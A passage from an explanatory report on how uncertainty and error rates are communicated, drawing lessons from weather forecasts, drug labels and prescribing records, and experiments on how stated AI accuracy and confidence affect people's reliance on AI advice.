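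The largest test outside a laboratory was the Weather Game, an online game that the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, developed with academic researchers. More than 8,000 people played as an ice cream seller deciding when and where to sell. Mylne reports that players who saw the chance of rain did better on average than those who saw only a weather symbol. Giving the chance as a number, such as 40%, also worked better than giving it as a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low. The extra information did not confuse players when the simple forecast was enough to decide.

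People who are good with numbers may benefit more from seeing numerical uncertainty. In three road-salting studies reported in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), more numerate participants made better decisions when they saw it, but no group did substantially worse with it than without it.

Mylne (2026) returned to the subject in a two-part review, *Probability forecasts*. According to the Met Office's summary, *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*, the review concludes that forecasters have been wrong to assume that people can't understand probabilities or will lose confidence in a forecast that includes them. The Met Office employs Mylne and already uses probability forecasts in its website and app, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Ripberger and colleagues independently reached much the same view.

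### What does "30% chance of rain" mean?

Many people can't say what a "30% chance of rain" means. It usually means roughly that it will rain somewhere in the forecast area on 30% of days like this one. Some people think it means rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. Ripberger and colleagues cite five studies in which a majority or a substantial share of the public got the meaning wrong.

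This is weaker evidence against probabilities than it appears. Murphy and colleagues argued in 1980 that people understand the number but are unsure what event it refers to. Juanchich and Sirota later offered people a simpler correct answer, that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, and the vast majority chose it. People can also make a good decision about whether to take an umbrella without knowing exactly how the probability is defined.

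If a model labels a long summary "90% confident", the figure could refer to each claim or to the whole summary, and the two probabilities can differ greatly. A developer should say which one it means, for example "a 90% chance that every claim in this summary is correct". It could also state the chance of error, "a 10% chance of at least one error". In a 2009 study by Joslyn and colleagues, adding the chance of no rain to a forecast reduced misunderstandings of the chance of rain.

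### Professional users

Emergency managers and companies that buy forecasts resemble deployers more than students do, but there is much less experimental evidence about them. Ramos and colleagues ran one small experiment at a scientific conference, mostly with scientists and hydrology practitioners. Participants had to decide whether to open a gate to protect a city from a larger loss, which would flood farmland and require them to pay compensation. Mylne reports that they made more money when they saw the uncertainty in the river forecast. Without it, they were too cautious and opened the gate too often. The students in the salting game mostly took too many risks, but a developer can't assume that users without probabilities will always do so.

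Professionals do not always want more information. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told atmospheric scientists in 2013 that 61 models of a storm's track were not helpful. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. *Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs for decision-making* (Ponzano, Joly and colleagues, 2025) states that many users still struggle to interpret probabilistic forecasts. *Visual Communication of Probabilistic Information to Enhance Decision Support* (Heggli, Hatchett and colleagues) suggests showing emergency managers the weather's potential impacts alongside the probabilities.

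Mylne describes weather warning services that forecasters develop with emergency planners, who choose in advance which decisions the warnings should support. An AI developer could similarly agree with a large customer which errors matter and how likely an error must be before the customer would act. It would need a separate agreement with each customer, since even the German emergency managers mentioned earlier had different thresholds.

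For about 25 years, according to Mylne (2025), the Met Office has also supplied offshore customers with forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. This long use suggests that the customers find the forecasts valuable, but it does not show how much the forecasts improved their decisions. Mylne's earlier review concentrated on the general public and left out services for particular businesses.

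### What the students had that deployers often lack

In LeClerc's salting game, the stated chances were calibrated, meaning that the temperature fell below freezing about as often as the forecasts indicated. In Burgeno's first snow experiment, half the students saw chances of heavy snow between 30% and 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance. These probabilities did not increase trust. In the fourth experiment, where the stated chances matched the outcomes, they increased trust and improved decisions. The two experiments differed in other ways, including the number of forecasts, so calibration may not be the whole explanation. Still, developers should not expect untested confidence scores to bring the benefits seen in these studies.

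The students also learned the temperature seconds after each decision, whether or not they had salted. A deployer usually finds out whether an output was right only if someone checks it or a customer complains, so it may learn very little about the outputs it accepts. It can learn more by checking a random sample of them, as the insurer could for $400 a month.

Finally, the students knew exactly what salt and accidents cost. A hospital may have only a rough idea of how much harm a missed diagnosis does, and the developer will know even less. But a deployer can estimate its break-even error rate once and program its software to send every output with a higher chance of error to a checker, whereas the students made a new choice every night and could ignore the advice. The deployer's employees would then not have to judge whether a 10% chance of error is worth worrying about, which is the kind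 of judgement the students got wrong most often.

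## Trials and prescribing records on drug labels

Doctors who prescribe drugs are closer to a deployer's position than the students in the salting game, who played for small sums and saw the result within seconds. A manufacturer tests a drug on groups of people and reports how often it helped and how often it did harm. The doctor then decides whether to prescribe it to each new patient. Hospitals and insurers choose which drugs to stock or pay for, much as a deployer chooses a model for thousands of cases. Pharmacies and insurers keep records, so researchers can study what these professionals actually did.

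Drug labels are only a partial parallel for AI. A drug maker normally has to show in trials that a drug works before selling it, and a regulator reviews the evidence. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, and no regulator has to approve a system card. A drug also stays the same for decades, so evidence about it remains useful, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

### What the labels leave out

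In the United States, a drug's label is a long document for doctors, separate from the sticker on the bottle. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company drafts the label and the FDA reviews and approves it. The label has 17 standard sections, with the evidence on benefits in section 14 and the safety data elsewhere. Popular medical reference works reprint parts of the label, so its omissions reach many readers.

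*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives examples of drug labels that omitted trial results. Doctors sometimes add Abilify, an antipsychotic, to a patient's antidepressant. Its label stated that the drug "was superior to placebo" at lowering average depression scores, but did not give the size of the difference. In the trials, scores on a 60-point scale improved by 3 points more with Abilify than with placebo. The label of Zometa, which treats high blood calcium caused by cancer, warned that twice the approved dose could damage the kidneys, but omitted that 33% of trial patients died at that dose, compared with 19% at the approved dose.

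FDA guidance suggested leaving out detailed results in some cases, partly because figures from one trial might not carry over to ordinary practice. OpenAI warns readers about its hallucination rates for a similar reason. Schwartz and Woloshin reply that doctors can't judge how well a drug works without figures, and that the FDA should explain what the figures mean instead of omitting them. A developer could likewise publish a rate and describe how its test cases differ from ordinary use.

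Doubts about the evidence also tend not to reach doctors. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers thought important. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) found that official documents for clinicians in Europe rarely mentioned concerns about the reliability of the evidence. Surveys suggest that many doctors overestimate the strength of the evidence behind FDA approvals.

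### The Drug Facts Box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, designed a one-page summary called the Drug Facts Box. Its main part is a table showing how often each good or bad outcome occurred with the drug and without it. In the Abilify trials, for example, 25% of patients on the drug developed a severe inability to keep still, compared with 4% on placebo. Most of the data come from FDA review documents, which are public but often hundreds of pages long.

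Ordinary readers can use such a table. Dartmouth Medical School's *Inside the Box* (2007) tested one for tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Of 274 participants, 89% found the share of women who got a blood clot while taking the drug, and 71% could work out the difference in cancer rates between the drug and placebo. Most participants came through public medical lectures or a centre that helps patients make decisions, so they were probably more interested in medicine than most people.

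In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two randomised trials that also tested choices. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes both. In each trial, participants saw advertisements for two drugs with invented names but real data. In the heartburn trial, 109 people also saw a box for each drug, while 122 saw the standard "brief summary", a text listing risks and side effects. The other trial used drugs for preventing heart attacks and death. Veeva's *The drug facts box helping consumers understand drugs for risk reduction*, a registry entry for that trial, reports that the researchers dialled random telephone numbers and enrolled 260 people aged 35 to 70.

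| | Box | Standard summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Knew how much a statin cut the risk of a heart attack | 72% | 9% |

The figures on choices and side effects come from HealthDay's coverage of the trials when they appeared. In the prevention trial, 65% of people without the box overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

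These are very large differences, but the standard summary contained no figures on benefits at all. The trials therefore show how much readers gain from having the numbers, and reveal little about whether a table is the best way to present them. (Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest, as co-founders and shareholders of Informulary, a company set up to produce such boxes.)

*Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) tested the effect of layout alone. The study gave 2,305 UK adults the same figures about either antibiotics for ear infections or the flu vaccine, as a table or as plain text. People given the table answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 69.7% for people given the text. The table helped at every level of education and numeracy. About six weeks later, without seeing the figures again, both groups got less than a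 third right.

The layout helped, but much less than adding the missing figures had in the 2009 trials. A developer that has to choose should probably measure and publish an error rate it now omits before it redesigns its tables. Deployers will also need to keep the table at hand, because they are unlikely to remember it.

The table did not change what people chose. Of those who saw it, 63.4% would have recommended the treatment to a relative, compared with 61.3% of those who read the text. This is consistent with the heartburn trial, where one drug was clearly better, because Brick and colleagues deliberately used treatments with no clear best option, so people who understood the figures could still reasonably disagree. A deployer choosing between two models at the same price faces a choice like the one in the heartburn trial, but a deployer deciding whether to use a model at all may have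 no clear best option, since the answer depends on its own costs.

Some readers also took "out of 100 people" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people. Of the participants who left comments, 7.9% mentioned the sample size, and many of them made this mistake. A developer that writes "5 out of 100 answers are wrong" should therefore state separately how many answers it tested.

### Percentages, explanations and comparisons

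In 2011 Woloshin and Schwartz published a trial that tested five number formats with 2,944 US adults. According to NEJM Clinician, the formats were percentages, counts per 1,000, counts with varying denominators, and percentages combined with either kind of count. On average, people answered 13 or 14 of 18 questions correctly. Percentages alone worked as well as percentages with counts, and sometimes better, so Woloshin and Schwartz dropped the counts from the box. This fits the earlier evidence that counts help mainly in problems with a base rate.

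Another trial of the same size tested adding short explanations to the box. Some drugs reduce cholesterol without any proof that they prevent heart attacks. When the box explained this, 71% of people chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that had only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% without the explanation. A brief note about the safety of new drugs had a larger effect, raising the share who chose an older drug over an equally effective new one from 34% to 53%.

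Benchmark scores, like cholesterol levels, are easy to measure but may not predict the outcomes people care about. If developers explained this beside the score, deployers might give more weight to results from real use. Some might also prefer an older model with a longer record, which a developer launching a new one may not want.

The FDA ran its own experiments after Congress asked it in 2010 to consider requiring standard numerical summaries in drug advertising. *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* describes three. In a study of television and print advertisements, percentages and counts helped people recall a drug's benefits and risks, and tables and bar charts worked better than other visual aids. But the numbers did not change people's attitudes to the drug or their intention to take it. In a study of box formats, using a heartburn drug,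 numbers affected perceptions and intentions as well as knowledge. Adding the difference between two percentages, or a label such as "more likely", did not improve recall further.

The third study, which included physicians, found that reporting placebo-group results may help both physicians and consumers. If 10% of patients taking a drug report a side effect and 9% report it on placebo, the drug probably causes few of those cases. Standard leaflets don't make clear which symptoms the drug causes, so *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects*, a randomised survey, tested whether drug facts boxes do.

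The natural comparison for an AI model is the error rate of whoever does the work now. An insurer that learns that a model misreads 5% of forms can better judge that figure if it also knows whether its clerks misread 3% or 8%. The developer usually can't supply the clerks' rate, but it could report how well people did on its own test cases and encourage customers to measure their staff the same way.

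Most participants in this research were consumers, while deployers can employ specialists, but professional training may not protect people from misleading wording. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a Geneva survey in which the framing of trial results biased doctors about as much as patients. Respondents judged best when they saw survival, deaths and the relative reduction in deaths together.

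### The argument over numbers on labels

Despite these results, the FDA decided against requiring a standard box in advertising. Its reviewers liked the idea when they drafted some boxes in a pilot project, but found it hard to summarise drugs with several uses or many trials. One of its outside advisers asked how anyone would decide which risks to include. Another preferred a sentence or two of explanation when studies conflict, because a single number could look more certain than it is. The FDA accepted that a box might work for drugs with one use and straightforward data, but concluded that no single format would work for all drugs.

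Numbers can also put people off a useful drug. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment with mock advertisements that gave prominent figures for severe side effects. People who saw them thought the drug was riskier and less effective, and were less likely to ask a doctor about it. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to worry about this, though their US trade association told HealthDay in 2009 that it did not oppose giving consumers the data they need.

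Some at the FDA also favour numbers. KPBS (2014) reported that Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, called the guides given to patients with some drugs "remarkably nonquantitative". FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information* (2023) argues that numbers give consumers a more accurate idea of a drug than words do. It recommends including the control group's results, using the same denominator throughout, and putting absolute rates beside relative ones. These recommendations are not binding and apply only to companies that choose to include numbers. According to AgencyIQ's *FDA makes significant qualitative changes in its final guidance on quantitative information*, the FDA announced another study the following April, noting that it was "not fully understood" how consumers interpret specific numerical claims.

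The objection about complexity is stronger for general-purpose AI models, which have far more uses than any drug. But Schwartz and Woloshin make a separate box for each use of a drug. A developer could do the same for its model's most common business uses, such as reading forms or summarising medical notes, and state clearly that it has no error-rate figures for the rest.

### What "common" and "rare" mean to patients

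European medicine leaflets use five terms for how often side effects occur, each with an official definition. In 2002 Berry, Knapp and Raynor asked people what probability they thought each term meant.

| Word | Official meaning | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very common | more than 10% | 65% |
| Common | 1–10% | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 8% |
| Very rare | less than 0.01% | 4% |

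Two years later the same researchers asked 120 patients to estimate the risk of side effects from a statin. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, while those who saw a percentage put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%. Patients who saw percentages still overestimated the risk of pancreatitis, but by much less. Many European leaflets now put a number beside the word, such as "may affect up to 1 in 10 people".

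If the insurer in the earlier examples read "errors are rare" in the same way, it would expect an error rate of 8%. That is above its break-even rate of 6.7%, so it would check all 10,000 forms for $20,000 a month. At the top of the official range for "rare", 0.1%, the model would make 10 errors, costing $300. Readers of climate reports likewise took "very likely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended. A developer may therefore make an accurate model sound worse than it is by calling errors "rare" or correct answers "very likely" instead of giving numbers.

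### What warnings did to prescribing

The strongest warning the FDA can require on a label is a boxed warning, which has a black border and appears at the top. The FDA also issues public advisories and has companies write to doctors. In 2012 Dusetzina and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of the effects of such communications. Some communications had quick and strong effects, but many had delayed effects or none.

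They also found that when the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, for instance with blood tests, doctors often prescribed the drug less and increased monitoring only briefly. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs for cancer patients, cites the same pattern. It adds that advisories affect new prescriptions but not existing ones, and that doctors sometimes respond to boxed warnings by switching to another class of drug. AI developers commonly give similar advice, telling customers to check a model's important outputs. If deployers behave like these doctors, some will check for only a few weeks, and others will stop using the model.

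Warnings about one group of patients also affected others. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning that antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. Lu and colleagues (2014) studied 11 US health plans and found that, in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was lower than expected from earlier trends by about 31% among adolescents, 24% among young adults and 15% among older adults. The boxed warning then covered only children and adolescents. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose among adolescents and young adults. Lu and colleagues interpreted this as a rise in suicide attempts, but other researchers disputed that interpretation.

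The antidepressant warning included good numbers: the risk was 4% on the drugs and 2% on placebo, and no suicides had occurred in the trials. But many people probably learned of the warning from news reports and never saw those figures. A developer that finds a serious weakness in one use of its model should expect some customers to abandon other uses too. It could reduce this by naming the uses it has tested and found unaffected.

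A warning can also be wrong. From 2008 the FDA warned of possible psychiatric side effects from varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* found that prescriptions fell by 38.0% in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and also fell among veterans. The paper suggests that the decline may have harmed public health, since smoking is so dangerous. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in serious psychiatric side effects, and the FDA removed the boxed warning.

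Warnings seem to work better when they give clear instructions. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* examined two warnings about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia in Scotland. The 2004 warning told doctors not to use two named drugs for behavioural symptoms, while the 2009 warning covered the whole class and left more to their judgement. The evidence that prescribing fell in response was much stronger for the 2004 warning. The warnings also reached doctors in different ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

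Few of these studies can separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events at the time. In Canada, sales of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone peaked in May 2007, the month an article in a medical journal linked it to heart attacks, and had already fallen substantially before the official warning in November. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* could not determine whether the warning had any further effect. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, which studied a warning about a bladder drug, notes that studies tend to find smaller or more mixed effects when they account for earlier trends.

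### Better understanding, similar prescribing

In trials of the Drug Facts Box, most people understood the numbers, and many chose better drugs as a result. Prescribing records, however, show that doctors often ignored official information or overreacted to it.

*Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention*, a review of 62 trials, found both patterns in the same field. In these trials, patients or their doctors were given an estimate of the patient's risk of heart disease. This resembles per-case confidence more than an aggregate error rate, because it applies to one person. People who received an estimate understood the risk much more accurately, and patients' health risks improved slightly. But in the seven studies that measured doctors' prescribing, the odds that they prescribed a drug to reduce the risk were only 16% higher, with a 95% interval from 20% lower to 69% higher,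 so the effect could be zero or quite large.

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Participants in the box trials chose between two imaginary prescriptions with the figures in front of them. A doctor has a patient waiting, who may have asked for a particular drug, and is also influenced by habit and clinical guidelines. Most boxed warnings also cover only harms, and a doctor who learns only that a drug is riskier than expected still doesn't know whether its benefits are worth the risk. The box trials are probably the better guide to a deployer's purchasing decision, which a team can make over weeks with the documents open. The prescribing records are more relevant to the deployer's employees, who handle one case after another and may have read the developer's warnings months ago, if at all.

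### Labels that doctors overlook

Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could disturb the heart's rhythm in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning and the manufacturer wrote to doctors across the United States. Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared prescriptions before and after these warnings at three sites. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26% to 24% at one site, from 30% to 28% at another and from 60% to 58% at the third. The manufacturer took the drug off general sale in 2000.

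Doctors also skipped checks that labels called for. Wagner and colleagues (2006) used data from ten US health plans to study drugs whose boxed warnings recommended a laboratory test before treatment, and found that patients started the drug without the test in about half of cases. These studies can't show whether doctors hadn't read the warning, had forgotten it or disagreed with it.

Length is one likely reason that drug labels are neglected. In 2006 the FDA introduced a layout that begins with a short summary, "Highlights", followed by a table of contents. Highlights includes any boxed warning, the approved uses and doses, the main side effects, and a list of recent major changes to the label. A similar list of changes at the front of a system card would help returning customers see at once whether a score had changed since launch.

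Little research seems to have examined whether the redesign changed how doctors prescribe. Twenty years later, Wang and colleagues still describe labels as long and hard to navigate. Highlights also has no section for trial results, so a doctor who reads only Highlights learns what the drug is for and what harm it can do, but not how well it works.

Nonprescription drug labels in the United States have for years used a short, standard "Drug Facts" format. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, found that these labels communicate poorly when readers have to combine information from several parts. Deployers have to do the same if a system card gives the error rate in one chapter, the test settings in another and the known weaknesses in a third.

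## Experiments that state an AI system's overall accuracy

An AI system's accuracy figure is an average over many cases, like a trial result on a drug label. Its effect on users is easier to study than the effect of a drug label, because researchers can show everyone the same AI advice and vary only what they say about its accuracy.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

In the best-known experiments of this kind, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people on 40 real speed dates would want to see their date again. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in an earlier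 test. These statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies that made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that participants who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. The effect was modest, with final answers agreeing with the model about 80% of the time when the stated accuracy was high and about 75% when none was given. Stated accuracy explained 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it.

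Halfway through, participants saw a score sheet showing their own accuracy and the model's on the first 20 dates. The model's score was 80% for everyone. After that, stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching. A bonus for right answers made no detectable difference in either half.

In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then saw it score either 55% or 100%. The stated figure still had a clear effect on reliance among those who saw a perfect score, but no detectable effect among those who saw 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated figures that were further apart, 50% and 90%, and these affected reliance even among people who saw a score of 55%. The observed score affected reliance whichever figure people had read.

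Participants seem to have judged the model against their own performance. In the first experiment, people in every group agreed with the model more often after seeing the score sheet, even those who had read that its accuracy was 95% and then saw that it was 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had predicted as well as the model. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest asking people to make their own predictions before they use a model, so that they learn how well they do the task. A deployer could do this with its staff during a pilot.

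However, a score on 20 cases is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 80% runs from 58% to 92%, and a model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or worse in about one in eight such pilots. A deployer could easily reject a good model. A deployer whose cases resemble the developer's test cases should give more weight to a published figure based on thousands of test cases.

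Many deployments also have no score sheet, so employees may go on relying on the stated figure for much longer than these participants did.

### Other tests of a stated figure

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found a larger effect. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, they got 51% right, no better than guessing. They got 62% right when they saw the answers of a model that was right 87% of the time, and 75% when they also read that it was about 87% accurate, which was still less than they would have got by copying it every time.

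Lai and Tan then gave other groups false accuracy figures for the same model. Even people told that it was 50% accurate, the rate expected from guessing, followed it more than people given no figure. The extra reliance disappeared when the statement continued, "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times". Perhaps any percentage makes a model look well tested until the reader thinks about what it means. A developer whose model has poor accuracy should therefore add a plain comparison, such as "no better than guessing".

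Other experiments found little or no effect. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also studied deceptive text, found that guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. Gaole He and colleagues asked 281 people to approve or reject loan applications with advice from an AI system. Telling them that the system was 75% accurate did not significantly change how often they followed its advice. People who saw the figure made the right final decision 55% of the time, compared with 54% for those who did not. The system was right on 7 of the 10 applications.

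He and colleagues gave a third group analogies in case people had not understood what 75% meant. One compared the system's accuracy to that of a five-day weather forecast, and another to the punctuality of French trains. The analogies did not improve reliance, and accuracy in this group fell to 48%. The researchers suspect that people understood the figure but overestimated their own skill at judging loans.

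The loan result is consistent with the speed-dating experiments, where stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as stating no figure. People may already assume that a model is right about three times in four, in which case only a much higher figure would change their behaviour. The extra reliance on a "50% accurate" model does not fit this explanation.

### Confident accusations

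Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, varied a system's overall accuracy and its confidence in each judgement. Their 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents and decided whether each was true. A fictitious AI system, with an accuracy of either 54% or 89%, gave its own judgement on a slider that ran from certain lie to certain truth. Participants answered on the same slider.

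Participants stayed closer to the more accurate system's judgments. When it judged an account to be a lie, they moved an average of 17 points out of 100 towards judging it truthful, compared with 22 points for the less accurate system. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, likewise found that accuracy generally affected reliance more than confidence did.

The more confident the system was that an account was false, the further participants' answers were from its judgement. The slider accounts for part of this, since someone who always answers in the middle will be further from a confident judgement than from a hesitant one. But the gap did not grow in the same way when the system was confident that an account was true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people presume others are honest and are reluctant to call someone a liar. Employees who review a bank's fraud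 alerts may be similarly reluctant to accuse someone, even when the alert is very likely to be right.

The participants' corrections made the better system's results worse, lowering the AUC from 0.90 to 0.76. With the weaker system, the participants did about as well as the system alone (AUCs of 0.57 and 0.54).

People can also forget a stated figure. Loconte and colleagues excluded 52 of the 493 people they recruited because those 52 could not identify the system's accuracy from six options after the task.

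### What 76% means for a single puzzle

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. The students read that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time in the past. They chose the correct panel 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation of the answer then made them more confident but no more accurate.

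The AI's overall accuracy of 76% was a poor guide to the puzzles on which the students disagreed with it. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 206 cases, and the percentages that Cohen and colleagues report imply that the AI was right in only 108 of these, or 52%. After seeing its answer, the students got 103 of the 206 right, so copying the AI every time would have gained them only five more. Their overall score was still below the 76% or so that copying the AI should give, which makes them seem to have trusted it far too little. The experiment can't show whether stating the figure caused this, because every student read it.

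An AI system is usually less accurate than its overall figure on questions where a competent person disagrees with it, because the person agrees with many of its right answers. The table shows this for a system that is 90% accurate on yes-or-no questions, assuming its errors are independent of the person's.

| Accuracy of the person alone | How often the AI is right when they disagree |
| --- | --- |
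| 60% | 86% |
| 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 32% |

To turn the developer's "90% accurate" figure into advice for its staff, a deployer also needs to know how accurate they are without the system. Novices should usually defer to this system and experts should usually overrule it, but both would read the same figure in the developer's documents.

### Can one figure guide many decisions?

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every output, but it can affect users' reliance on some outputs more than others. Users also have information about each case, and the figure can help them decide when to act on that information.

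Suppose a clerk feels sure about half of all claims, and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest. An AI system is right on 80% of both kinds. Alone, the clerk would get 77.5% right and the system 80%. If the clerk used their own answer when sure and the system's answer when unsure, 87.5% of the answers would be right. The best policy depends on the system's accuracy. The clerk should always follow the system if it were 97% accurate, and should never follow it if it were 55% accurate.

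Relying on an AI selectively works only if people can tell when their own answers are likely to be right. The students with the puzzles tried to do this. When the AI's answer conflicted with theirs, they adopted it 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own answer, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. But if people overestimate their skill, as He and colleagues suspect, they will keep too many of their wrong answers.

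The experiments give only weak evidence that an overall figure helps people select which answers to follow. In the hotel review experiment, people who read that the model was 87% accurate followed its right answers significantly more often than its wrong ones. People who saw the same answers without the figure also followed the right ones more often, but the difference was not significant. Settling the question would require knowing whether the figure made the difference larger, which Lai and Tan do not report.

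More detailed information can lead people to accept more of an AI system's advice without helping them judge whether it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, explanations, or both. Participants relied on the advice appropriately, accepting it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, in 61.8% of cases when they saw only the overall advice and 66.9% when they saw everything. The rate rose because they accepted more of the advice, and they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. Accepting all of the advice would have raised the rate to 75%.

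### Error rates by task or type of case

A developer can give users more information by reporting a separate rate for each task or type of case, as in the earlier example of typed and handwritten forms. In the puzzle experiment, the 76% figure combined two AI systems and so hid the difference between them. One had an accuracy of 87.9%, and the other had solved 10 of 16 puzzles (62.5%). Each student worked with one system and then the other, but read the same figure for both. Separate figures would have given students a reason to rely more on the more accurate one.

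Professionals can also misjudge which tasks suit a model. In a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants did better with GPT-4 on tasks within its abilities. On a task chosen to be beyond it, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

Users may not work out such patterns from the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams using an AI tool with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even though failures on easy tasks might be expected to worry people more.

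Few experiments have directly tested the effect of giving people error rates for subgroups of cases. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI errors, lists one experiment in which participants received descriptions of an AI's accuracy on particular kinds of case. In that experiment, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested 225 people on fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. This is stronger evidence of selective reliance than any of the experiments that gave a single accuracy figure, though it comes from one set of studies with short tasks.

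A subgroup's error rate is useful only if the user can recognise which cases belong to that subgroup, which is easy for handwriting but hard for "patients with unusual symptoms". Each rate also needs enough test cases. If a developer divides 400 test items equally among ten types and finds 2 errors in one type, the measured error rate for that type is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. A developer should therefore choose a few groups that users can recognise and that differ substantially in error rate, and test each of them thoroughly.

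### Error rates in front of a jury

Deployers may also want error rates for their legal defence. In a 2025 study by Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed.

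| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its all-clear results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn it makes mistakes. The result in the third row may also have another explanation. If the AI's all-clear results are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see.

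The last row gives radiologists a reason to accept an AI's findings even when they disagree. In the screening programme described earlier, 85% of the model's flags were false, so a radiologist who rejected one would usually be right. But a patient will sue only if the rejected flag was right, and a jury that doesn't know how many flags are false may conclude that the radiologist ignored a reliable warning. In a 2026 interview with AJMC, Bernstein said that telling people the error rates reduces the radiologist's legal liability.

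A hospital therefore has an interest in getting these rates from the developer before it buys, and in keeping a record of them. It needs to know, for patients like its own, what share of flags are false and what share of all-clear results are wrong. An overall accuracy figure could hurt its defence, because "95% accurate" makes a flag that the radiologist rejected sound much more reliable than it was. The rates could also count against a hospital that knew its system missed many bleeds and let doctors rely on it anyway. The study did not test that case, and it measured opinions about the radiologist, not about the hospital or the developer.

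How the doctor uses the AI also affects blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up with nearly 300 mock jurors. About 75% found the radiologist at fault for missing a bleed if the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 53% if the radiologist had first read it without the AI. Reading every scan twice takes time, but it would also give the hospital a record of how often its radiologists and the AI disagree, and which was right.

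## Experiments that show confidence for each case

Employees can't use an overall accuracy figure to decide which outputs to check, but a confidence score on each output might help them. Experiments have mostly found that people rely on the model more when the score is high, but not that this improves their decisions.

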